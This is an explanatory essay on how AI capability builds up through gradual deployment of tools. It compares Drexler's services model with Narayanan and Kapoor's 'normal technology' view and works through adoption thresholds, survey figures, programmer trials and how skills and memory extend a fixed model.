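# How AI capabilities build up through the gradual deployment of tools

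## What builds up when AI tools are deployed step by step

Artificial intelligence reaches most offices as tools. A firm buys a program that summarises documents or drafts letters. Staff check the results, someone adjusts the settings when they are poor, and after some months the firm gives the program more of the work. A gradual-accumulation model of AI progress is any account in which AI's abilities, and its effects on the world, are the sum of many small improvements of this kind, each put to use separately. If such an account is right, no single step is very large, and people have some chance to notice a mistake at one step before they take the next. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what we take to be accumulating, and where.

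### Models, tools and agents

A *model* is the trained network. The models behind today's office products are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and the model's abilities then stay fixed until the developer trains it again. A *tool* is a product built on a model that does a bounded task at a person's request, such as listing the termination clauses in a contract. An *agent* is a system built on a model that carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no approval in between. Given the same contract, an agent might look up earlier deals with the supplier, draft amendments and send them to the other side. The difference between a tool and an agent is one of degree, and depends on how much the system does before a person next checks it.

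A model's *harness* is the software that turns it into a tool or an agent. It consists of the model's instructions, memory, search tools, connections to other programs and checks on its output. Two products that use the same model can differ greatly in what they can do because their harnesses differ.

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to real use, whether inside its developer's company or by customers. *Adoption* is the decision of workers or firms to use a deployed tool for a given task. The gap between the two is larger than headlines suggest. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association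 survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11 per cent the year before.

So whether doctors have adopted AI depends on the task. Figures for firms also depend on what is counted. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) attributes part of the wide spread in published estimates to differences in how researchers define and measure adoption. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the developer of the Claude models, puts the share of US employees using AI at work at 40 per cent, double the share two years earlier. This shows fast growth in the number of people who use AI for something, but it does not measure how many tasks they use it for or how much of each task the AI does.

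### Three places where capability can sit

*Model capability* is what the model can do alone. It is stored in the weights, so it rises only when a developer trains a new version, which can then reach every customer at once. *System capability* is what the model can do inside its harness. The harness is software, so a firm can raise this capability in an afternoon, for example by adding a list of its standard clauses to the instructions. *Organisational capability* is what a workplace using the system can produce. It depends on people and routines, such as who checks what, which cases go straight to an expert, and what the staff have learned to distrust. It is slow to build and hard to copy, and some of it is lost when staff leave.

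Much confusion about AI progress comes from measuring capability in one of these places and drawing conclusions about another. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work that both men reviewed in draft, repeats their example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recalling and applying memorised law, which language models do well, but it leaves out most of what legal practice requires. Narayanan notes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Although the score is decent evidence about the model, it is therefore weak evidence about a law firm that buys it.

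A firm's output can also climb for a year while the model it uses stays the same. The claim that AI is improving gradually may therefore be true of workplaces but not of models, or the reverse. The two best-known statements of the gradual view differ in which of these they emphasize.

### Drexler: a growing stock of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed starting from what AI systems are for, which is to provide services by performing tasks. He was arguing against a picture then common in discussions of advanced AI, in which a highly intelligent system is a single agent that has its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. His favourite example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then finished with the task. A translation service might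 draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still do nothing except translate.

In Drexler's account, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, and no single service needs to have it. Simpler services combine into complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. As developers add more services, the collection covers more of the tasks people want done. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services" and describes the approach to it as asymptotic, meaning that coverage keeps getting closer to complete without any particular moment when a general machine appears. Agents can be among the products that provide services, but Drexler denies that progress needs agents to drive it.

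The collection of services grows because one of them is the development of new services. Drexler breaks that work into parts that AI could take on: interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, building and testing systems, monitoring them once deployed, assessing user feedback, and upgrading. The later parts depend on deployment. In his example, a developer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, potentially millions of miles a day, and improve the driving software centrally, without any car having to learn by itself.

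He also has an argument that the process will speed up, and it is short enough to set out in full:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research and development, bit by bit.

The three-line argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its hypothesis, since anyone who grants that every human task will be automated has already granted that AI research will be. It also doesn't establish how fast this will happen. Drexler's concrete evidence was modest. It consisted of programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training methods within limits that human researchers had to define. He expected new ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but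 he thought that well before that changed, partial automation could shorten the wait between a researcher's idea and a working test of it.

Progress through gradual deployment need not be slow. In one chapter title, Drexler calls the automation of research "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", in which better AI produces better AI at an increasing pace. In another, he says human oversight need not prevent such fast progress.

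### Narayanan and Kapoor: four stages, each with a speed limit

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they concede that AI is a major technology. They mainly argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effects on society. They divide the chain into four stages, adapting the older theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides give an example, a measure and a limiting factor for each stage.

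| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks, i.e. standard tests | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
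| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The last two rows, early adoption and adaptation, are easy to confuse. In early adoption, people change their own habits, slowly but fairly predictably. Adaptation requires many people to change at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor are much less confident about its timing. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm done by the delay. The historical model is factories, which benefited from electrification only after their owners had reorganised production around it.

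Slow adoption also slows invention, because developers find out what to fix by watching a product in use. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took some two decades, because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before the cars could move to harder roads and collect the data for the next improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving. Firms keep much of what they know secret or never write it down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not and should not let developers run without limit.

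Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Some readers warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these readers misread it, because it forecast slow change in AI's effects, not an end to improvement in the models. The obstacles they expect to slow change lie outside the technology, so better models would not remove them. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve their own design.

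### Gradual need not mean slow

For Drexler, "gradual" means that progress comes in many small pieces, which can arrive very quickly. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it also means that the pieces take a long time to matter. They disagree about which loop sets the pace. Drexler's loop runs through research and development, where AI can take over one task after another, while Narayanan and Kapoor's runs through customers, managers and legislators.

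Drexler also considers customers. In *The Platform*, a later post, he divides the process of getting from an idea to its use into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually speed up all five. For instance, users need less training on a system that explains itself in conversation, and a system that monitors its own performance can reveal problems sooner. He expects the effect to be slow at first and faster as AI becomes more capable. I think Narayanan and Kapoor would accept these examples but deny that they reach the real obstacles, such as malpractice liability, which a better interface does not address.

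Both accounts are also partly advice. Drexler calls the services model both descriptive and prescriptive, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes the accounts harder to test, because a company's decision to ignore the advice would not disprove the description.

On the rival view, the decisive capability arises inside a general model or a laboratory before wide use, and the years of small tools supply money and practice. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) emerges in what *Lab vs. Life* describes as relative isolation. Superhuman AI researchers monitor training experiments, stop the weak ones early and give the computing power to the promising ones, so progress doesn't depend on customers. Proponents add that an AI that had mastered programming might carry its general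 skills into other fields with little feedback from use. Adoption would then follow quickly because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the position, such systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits constrain its progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that change could be too fast for human institutions and for slow trial and error.

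### A contract-review team

An invented example will help to keep these claims apart. A company's legal team reviews supplier contracts. Each contract takes 10 hours: 1 hour of intake (logging and classifying it), 3 hours of clause extraction (finding the terms on price, liability, termination and so on), 4 hours of drafting the changes the company wants, and 2 hours of review by a senior lawyer. The senior lawyers have 40 review hours a week between them, so the team finishes 20 contracts a week. At that pace the other steps take 160 hours a week, which we assume the rest of the staff can provide. Senior review is therefore the team's *bottleneck*, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process.

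Suppose a team buys a tool that extracts clauses from contracts. If the vendor switches to a newly trained model that misses fewer clauses, model capability has risen. If the team adds its own list of standard terms to the instructions and a check that compares every extracted clause with the original page, system capability has risen, even though the model is the same. If staff learn that the tool is reliable on ordinary supply contracts but poor on old leases, and start giving the leases to a person, organisational capability has risen. None of these changes guarantees that the team will review more contracts.

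Use of the tool could add capability, for this team or for people who have never heard of it, in several ways:

- Workers learn by practice which tasks to give the tool, how to ask and what to check.
- Firms and vendors build up instructions, memory, software and checks around a model that itself stays fixed.
- Corrections, ratings and records of failure become material for training the next model.
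- Firms reorganise their work around the tool, so that more of the time it saves turns into finished output.
- Revenue from customers pays for the computing power and research behind later models.
- AI researchers use the tools themselves and produce the next generation sooner.
- Developers who widen access in steps find faults that their own tests missed, and can fix them before more people depend on the system.

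## How workers adopt a tool and learn to use it

When a firm buys an AI tool, its staff still have to decide, task by task, whether to use it. They have to write the request, check the result, and sometimes redo the work themselves. On some tasks, this takes at least as much time as the tool saves. A slightly better model or a little practice can then make the tool worth using, and people who had ignored it for months may start to use it every day.

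### When a tool saves time

Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand. With the tool, the worker spends *a* hours on the request, which includes finding the right documents and explaining what she wants, and *c* hours checking the result. The tool succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, she throws the result away and does the task by hand. On average, then, the task takes

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

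hours with the tool. This is less than *h* exactly when

*p* > (*a* + *c*)/*h*.

For a tool to be worth using, its success rate has to exceed the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. A tool that fails most of the time can still be worth using on a long task if the result is quick to check. On a short task, even a tool that is right three times out of four can waste time.

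The contract-review team has tasks of both kinds. Let prompting and checking together take 0.8 hours for intake, 0.6 hours for clause extraction and 1 hour for drafting, and let the tool have the same success rate at all three steps. If the team uses the tool only where it saves time, each contract takes the following hours:

| Step | By hand (*h*) | Prompting and checking (*a* + *c*) | Threshold for *p* | Hours at *p* = 0.75 | Hours at *p* = 0.85 |
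|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 (by hand) | 0.95 |
| Clause extraction | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Drafting | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 8 | | | 4.35 | 3.6 |

At a success rate of 0.75, the tool nearly halves the work. The team still does intake by hand, because it would take 1.05 hours with the tool. At 0.85, the tool also passes the threshold for intake, and the three steps together take 3.6 hours.

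Intake contributes very little to that last gain. Of the 0.75 hours that the better model saves, 0.7 come from extraction and drafting, which the team already used the tool for, and 0.05 (three minutes) come from intake. A task that has only just crossed its threshold always saves very little, so the number of tasks that people hand to AI can rise by half, as it does here, while the new task adds almost nothing to the time saved. The team also doesn't finish more contracts, because the senior lawyers still spend 2 hours on each.

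All of this assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose instead that one failed extraction in ten goes undetected, and that the missed clause later leads to 40 hours of negotiation for the company. A failed extraction then takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.7 hours to deal with instead of 3, and the threshold for extraction rises from 0.2 to about 0.64. At a success rate of 0.75, the tool would still save about 0.7 hours per contract, down from 1.65. The person who uses the tool may never notice the difference, because whoever handles the dispute spends the 40 hours. Skimming the results also lowers *c*, which makes the tool look better on a timesheet while more failures go undetected.

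The formula also understates the tool's usefulness, because a failed draft often contains paragraphs worth keeping and a worker can ask again before she gives up.

Anthropic has published rough counterparts of these quantities for its Claude models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied about a million conversations from November 2025. The average task would have taken a person 3.1 hours alone and took 15.4 minutes with Claude, and 67 per cent of the tasks succeeded. At face value, these averages put the threshold at about 0.08, so the typical user was well above it. But Claude produced all three estimates by reading the conversations, and it could not see any checking that users did after they closed the window. The success rate is also probably higher than it would be on a random selection of office work, because people mostly don't bring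 Claude tasks they expect to fail. And Claude judged that users could have done only 88 per cent of the tasks without help. The other 12 per cent have no *h*, because the user could not have done the task alone, and the user has to ask whether an uncertain result is better than none.

In the same data, Claude's success rate on requests sent by firms' own software fell from around 60 per cent for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more. But longer tasks need a lower success rate to save time. If a five-hour task needs 15 minutes of prompting and checking, a rate above 5 per cent is enough. Appel and colleagues found that Claude also succeeded less often on more complex tasks, measured by the education they required, but that these tasks still saved more time after accounting for failures. Whether this holds in a law office depends mostly on *c*, the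 time spent prompting and checking, since a lawyer who must read every line of a long contract to check the result will spend far more than 15 minutes on it.

### Using a tool for part of the job

A worker has to fit many tasks into her day, along with the time she spends supervising a tool. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) builds an economic model around this constraint. In the model, a tool produces a fixed mix of tasks, such as a lot of research and a little drafting. The value of that mix depends on what the worker is short of, which may differ from what she spends her time on. A lawyer who drafts all day because she is good at it may gain little from a drafting tool if research is holding up her cases.

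Their condition for adopting a tool is

χ cos φ > ρ.

Here χ is how much work the tool produces per hour of supervision, and ρ is the value of an hour of the worker's own work. φ is the angle between the tool's mix of tasks and the mix the worker most needs more of, so cos φ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a tool that offers nothing she needs. A tool can therefore be faster than the worker at everything it does and still not be worth her time.

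A tool that passes this test need not take over the whole job. Each extra hour of supervision gives the worker more of the same mix, which she values less the more of it she has. Koren and colleagues therefore derive two levels of capability, an entry threshold above which some use is worthwhile and a higher "all-in" threshold above which she should spend all her time supervising. Between the two thresholds, partial use is her best choice, and it remains so until the tool or the job changes. If the job requires something the tool cannot supply at all, such as meeting the supplier in person, she never goes all-in, however capable the tool becomes.

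The model also predicts bursts of adoption. Each worker has a minimum capability below which she would not adopt even a perfectly matched tool. When a tool is 1 per cent above that minimum, she will adopt it if its mix lies within about 8 degrees of the one she needs. At 4 per cent above, the range is about 16 degrees. The range grows roughly with the square root of the excess capability, so it widens fastest just above the minimum. Koren and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why adoption sometimes takes off when a tool goes from not quite good enough to just good enough. However, the tools she already uses make her hours more productive, which raises the minimum for the next one.

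This means that steady improvement in AI models can produce unsteady changes in use, which matters for the gradual view of AI progress. The result comes from a theoretical model in which the worker knows how capable the tool is, while real workers have to find out. Still, it is a reason to read usage figures carefully. People who use a tool for an hour or two a week may not have got round to using it more, or they may already be using it as much as is worthwhile.

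### How far adoption has gone

The best long-running figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share using it rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By mid-2025 it had reached about 9 per cent, in line with the plans firms had reported to the Bureau (Federal Reserve, 2026).

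In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it "in any business function", which also includes simple jobs such as drafting emails. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and was 19.8 per cent on 3 May. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was 37 per cent. Use grew over those months among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms. Nearly 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with only about 14 per cent of retailers.

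The change of wording probably made a large difference. Late in 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question and, weighting firms by their number of employees, put adoption at 11 per cent and falling. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, uses the new question with the same kind of weighting and gives 32 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026. Many firms were probably already using AI for office chores that nobody there thought of as producing goods or services, since use is unlikely to have nearly tripled within a few weeks.

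Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. The share ranged from 78 per cent in the United States to 59 per cent in Australia, according to the Japanese trade site @IT in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The Census Bureau's figure for American firms is about a fifth. Some of the gap must come from the questions, because the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. Some may come from the mix of firms, because larger firms are more likely to use AI in both surveys, and the United States has a great many tiny firms.

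Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives about their own use of AI, which averaged 1.5 hours a week. @IT adds that 28 per cent did not use it at all, and that the average had risen by about half in less than a year. About nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity so far. Executives are not typical office staff, and averages like this hide very large differences between users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

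Similarly, many businesses try AI without building their work around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Although 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent two years earlier, only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Graduates of such a programme are hardly typical, so we can infer little about small firms in general from the 86 per cent. The gap between the two percentages is more interesting, because these owners are presumably unusually keen on new methods, yet most had not fully integrated AI.

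Anthropic counts tasks instead of firms, matching conversations with Claude to the tasks listed for each job in O*NET, a US database of occupations. The March 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that in 49 per cent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. An earlier edition had put the share at 36 per cent, but it barely changed between the January and March editions. The count is cumulative, and a task can be included after as few as 15 conversations in a sample of a million. The count does not measure how many people in an occupation use Claude for a given task.

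Appel and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each task by the share of the working day it takes up and by Claude's success rate at it, which changes the order of the occupations. Data entry workers come out near the top even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two is reading and entering data from documents, which takes up most of their day. Microbiologists drop because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that fills their time.

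### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from practice with a tool rather than from a better tool. A practised user spends less time explaining what she wants, which reduces *a*, and knows where the errors usually are, which reduces *c*. She also gives clearer instructions, which raises *p*.

She also learns which work to give the tool, and this can have the same effect as a better model. Suppose that 70 per cent of the team's contracts are ordinary, and that the tool handles intake correctly for 90 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the rest, such as old leases. Its overall success rate is 75 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent that intake requires. A team that treats all contracts alike will keep doing intake by hand. Once the staff can recognise the ordinary contracts at a glance, they can give those to the tool and save six minutes on each.

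The largest study of whether users improve is in Anthropic's March report, which sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from a single week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and found that the longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Those users might have brought easier tasks, so the report also compared people within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also allowing for the choice of model, the country and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

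Longer-term users were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. They also more often went back and forth with it over a draft instead of handing over a task and accepting the result. Anthropic's economists had earlier guessed that experienced users would delegate more.

These figures are consistent with learning by doing, but they could also arise if less successful users tend to quit. The study compares different people at one moment, so it omits anyone who signed up a year ago, got poor results and left. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 60 succeed 70 per cent of the time and 40 succeed 50 per cent of the time, for an average of 62 per cent. If half of the weaker group quit within six months, the average among the remaining users is 65 per cent, a rise of 3 percentage points without any learning. Controlling for the type of task would not remove this rise if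 both groups did the same tasks.

Self-selection causes a related problem, because people who signed up early may have been more technical from the start. Anthropic names both possibilities and hopes to separate them from learning as it collects more data. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and success is easier to recognise when a user states her goal clearly and says when she is satisfied, whether or not she succeeds more often. The gradual introduction of an AI assistant in a call centre provides a stronger test because economists could follow the same workers before and after.

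A second Anthropic study looks at what people know about the work itself, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, regardless of how long they had used Claude Code. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert at writing a reconciliation script if they can state exactly which rules it must enforce, while an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

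The study's strictest measure, verified success, required hard evidence such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Novices' sessions met it 15 per cent of the time, and sessions by people at the intermediate level or above met it 28 to 33 per cent of the time. These rates compare sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and were of similar value. Experts did only a little better than intermediates. When a session ran into trouble, novices ended with no code and not even partial success 19 per cent of the time, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs did only slightly better than people in other jobs, reaching verified success 34 per cent of the time against 29 per cent.

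For the contract team, this suggests that a lawyer using the tool for the first time may get more out of it than an assistant who has used it for half a year without learning much contract law. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for some other reason could make the user look more expert than she was.

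Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33 to 19 per cent, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 per cent. Practice, better models and a changing group of users may all have contributed, and the study cannot separate their effects.

For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spend three days studying how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either the free version of ChatGPT or other resources such as textbooks and videos. The ChatGPT group performed better on average. Earlier grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained most, but skill at using the model did. This skill was the ability to write a precise request, doubt the answer and try again. Students who lacked it gained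 little, and some seem to have done worse.

The result about prior knowledge appears to conflict with the Claude Code study, but the tasks were different. The students were using a model to learn a subject, while Claude Code users were directing one to do a job. Existing knowledge more plausibly matters when someone has to judge finished work. Also, only access to ChatGPT was randomized, so the students who were skilled at using it may have differed from the others in ways that grades do not capture. When Anand and Idan gave some novices a map of the topics to study and an order to take them in, results became less uneven. This finding is more useful to an employer because it suggests that some of what practised users know can be written into a procedure and given to newcomers on their first day.

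### Trials with programmers

If users were learning and models were improving, measured gains should grow from year to year. Programming is the best place to look, because researchers have studied it since the first coding assistants. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled 16 productivity estimates from 14 studies that appeared between 2022 and 2025. Each study compared programmers with and without AI on the time they took or the amount of code they produced.

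To make the studies comparable, Maier and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If productivity follows a bell curve, the average programmer with AI is more productive than about 63 per cent of those without it. The effect varied widely by setting. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, which tend to use short, self-contained tasks. In companies it was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with so few studies, and in open-source projects it was 0.01.

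Maier and colleagues then added the studies one by one in order of publication. The running estimate settled at 0.331 and did not rise, although the models improved greatly over those years. They conclude that the gains may not come mainly from either the power of the models or people's familiarity with AI.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A running average responds slowly to new results. If twelve early studies average 0.30 and four later ones average 0.45, the equally weighted average of all sixteen is only about 0.34. The mix of settings may also have shifted, and a few more field studies among the later ones could offset a real improvement in the tools. The analysis also does not follow individuals as they gain experience, so it cannot rule out learning by doing. And because the search for studies ended in December 2025, it does not cover the coding agents of 2026. The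 difference between laboratory and workplace is better supported, and it fits the adoption threshold. In a large, old codebase, explaining the context takes longer and checking takes much longer, so *a* and *c* go up while *p* probably goes down.

The best-known result comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19 per cent longer. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date, since both the models and the tools have changed a great deal. The misjudgement is still relevant because the adoption threshold depends on the real values of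 *a*, *c* and *p*, while workers can act only on their impression of them, and even these developers, who were experts at the work, misjudged the effect of AI. Workers who misread their results in this way cannot learn from practice which tasks to hand over.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported on it in early 2026. The raw results this time suggested a speed-up, with wide margins of error, but METR did not trust them. Some developers were no longer willing to join a study that made them work without AI on half of their tasks. Others took part but did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, which are likely to be the ones where it saves the most time. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit, and a comparison group will become harder to find as developers rely more on the tools.

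## How tools, instructions and memory extend a fixed model

An experienced user's knowledge of a tool helps only her until she writes it into the tool's harness. Every colleague who opens the tool then benefits the same day, although the model has not changed.

Tools, instructions and memory can extend a fixed model because a language model responds to everything in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once. The window holds the user's request and whatever the harness adds. Its size is limited, and models tend to do worse as irrelevant material fills it, so the harness has to supply what the task needs and leave out the rest.

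### The parts of a harness

*Retrieval* searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request, and the harness copies them into the window. This lets the contract team's tool quote a deal the company signed last week. Bakal (2026) objects in *Knowledge Activation* that this kind of search finds passages similar in meaning to the request, which aren't always useful for the task. A question about ending a supplier contract might bring up five termination clauses from other suppliers' contracts and miss the company's policy on who may sign a termination.

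*Connections* let the model read from other programs and act on them, such as by querying a database or sending an email. They specify which actions exist and how to perform them but, as Bakal points out, not when to use one or why the company prefers it. Mistakes here are also more serious, because an email to the wrong supplier has already been sent by the time anyone notices, whereas someone may catch a wrong passage in a draft before it is used.

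*Written instructions* often start as a single file that the harness loads at every session. Bakal cites conflicting results on such files. In one study they cut the running time of coding agents by 28 per cent, while in another they lowered the success rate and raised costs by over 20 per cent. A long file takes up room during every task, including the many it has nothing to do with. *Skills* are meant to avoid this. Each is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with templates, examples or small programs, and the agent opens it only when it seems relevant. An agent with a large library of skills may open the wrong one, and *SkillJuror* (2026) notes that earlier research found this to be a cause of failure.

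*Memory* carries information from one session to the next, such as notes, a summary or a list of unfinished jobs. It saves the user from explaining everything again. But a mistake that gets into memory comes back in every later session until someone finds it.

*Automatic checks* examine the output before a person sees it. The most dependable are small programs that apply the same rule every time, such as the one the contract team uses to compare extracted clauses with the original page. These programs reduce the time people spend checking, but they can't assess whether a proposed clause is wise. A second model can assess vaguer qualities, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

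*Division of work* among several agents lets one plan while others carry out parts of the job and another reviews the results. Each agent then needs only its own part of the material in its context window. The agents can also repeat steps without finishing, and copies of the same model tend to make the same errors. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) guarded against shared errors by having models from three different developers sort survey answers independently.

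### The life of one skill

Suppose the contract team's company has a framework agreement with its largest suppliers, and the notice period in this agreement overrides the one printed in each contract. The extraction tool hasn't been given this information, so it reports the printed period. One contract in 20 fails for this reason alone, and someone has to redo each failed extraction by hand, which takes 3 hours. At 20 contracts a week, the error adds 3 hours of work a week.

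People correct a fault themselves for some weeks before somebody reports it. Bakal led a project at Yahoo that gave the company's software engineers 87 skills for their AI coding assistants, and one of these skills is only for reporting faults in the others. It records what the engineer expected and whether the right skill was missing, incomplete or not loaded. Engineers filed 26 reports in the project's first 57 days.

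Next, someone writes a rule telling the tool to look for a reference to the framework agreement, open the current version in the contracts database and quote the notice period from there. "The notice period is 90 days" would be shorter, but it would become wrong as soon as the company renegotiated. Yahoo's skills also cite the official source behind their instructions, and each change has to pass a review against 24 criteria before it reaches users.

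The skill also needs a *trigger*, the words or circumstances that cause the harness to load it. The title of the framework agreement would work, since it appears in every contract the rule applies to. Yahoo's triggers include the text of error messages, which engineers tend to paste into their questions. But the triggers of different skills can conflict. Other Yahoo teams had published their own skills, and the assistant sometimes chose one of those by mistake. In one case it answered a question about a team's own system for building software with generic advice that was wrong for that team.

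To test the skill, the contract team could take 20 old contracts whose notice periods it already knows, 10 under the framework agreement and 10 not, and run the tool on each with and without the skill. It needs the 10 ordinary contracts because a skill can make the tool worse at work it was doing well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that in an early run of the main benchmark for skills, the model did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks. The worst results came on tasks where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice.

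If writing and testing the skill take 12 hours and it then fixes the error every time, it saves that much time in four weeks. But the skill can go out of date. The company may replace the framework agreement with one that has a different title, so the trigger no longer matches and the tool goes back to the printed period without warning. Some staff may also be using an old copy. Yahoo's engineers have to update their installed skills by hand, and an engineer with last month's version has no sign that its advice is out of date. By then people may have stopped checking the notice period because the tool had been getting it right.

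### What Yahoo and Microsoft learned

We can learn little about productivity from the Yahoo project, because Bakal measured almost nothing except opinions. Of Yahoo's roughly 2,000 engineers, 67 answered a survey, and the 40 who actively used the skills estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR found when programmers mistakenly thought AI had made them faster. The survey also had no control group, half of the active users had just received a better model, and 21 of the 40 came from the business unit that maintained the skills. Even among the active users, 36 per cent said that they would not notice if the skills disappeared or would adjust without measurable loss. Bakal did not analyse Yahoo's logs, which could have shown how often engineers used each skill.

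The project shows that a company can turn scattered documents into a working set of skills in about two months. Most of the knowledge was already written down, but experienced staff also have *tacit knowledge*, which they use without having recorded it, such as a sense of which supplier will agree to a lower price.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers in August 2026 and asked what AI let them do at work that they could not do before. In some of the 331 answers analysed, developers described turning this kind of judgement into specifications, tests and lasting memory for agents. From these answers Choudhuri and colleagues derive a learning loop, in which a developer solves a problem with AI, works to understand the solution, and writes down what a good solution looks like. The AI can then handle the next problem of that kind alone, which frees the developer for harder ones.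 The researchers argue that after a year of this, an agent has become a different system from the one the team installed.

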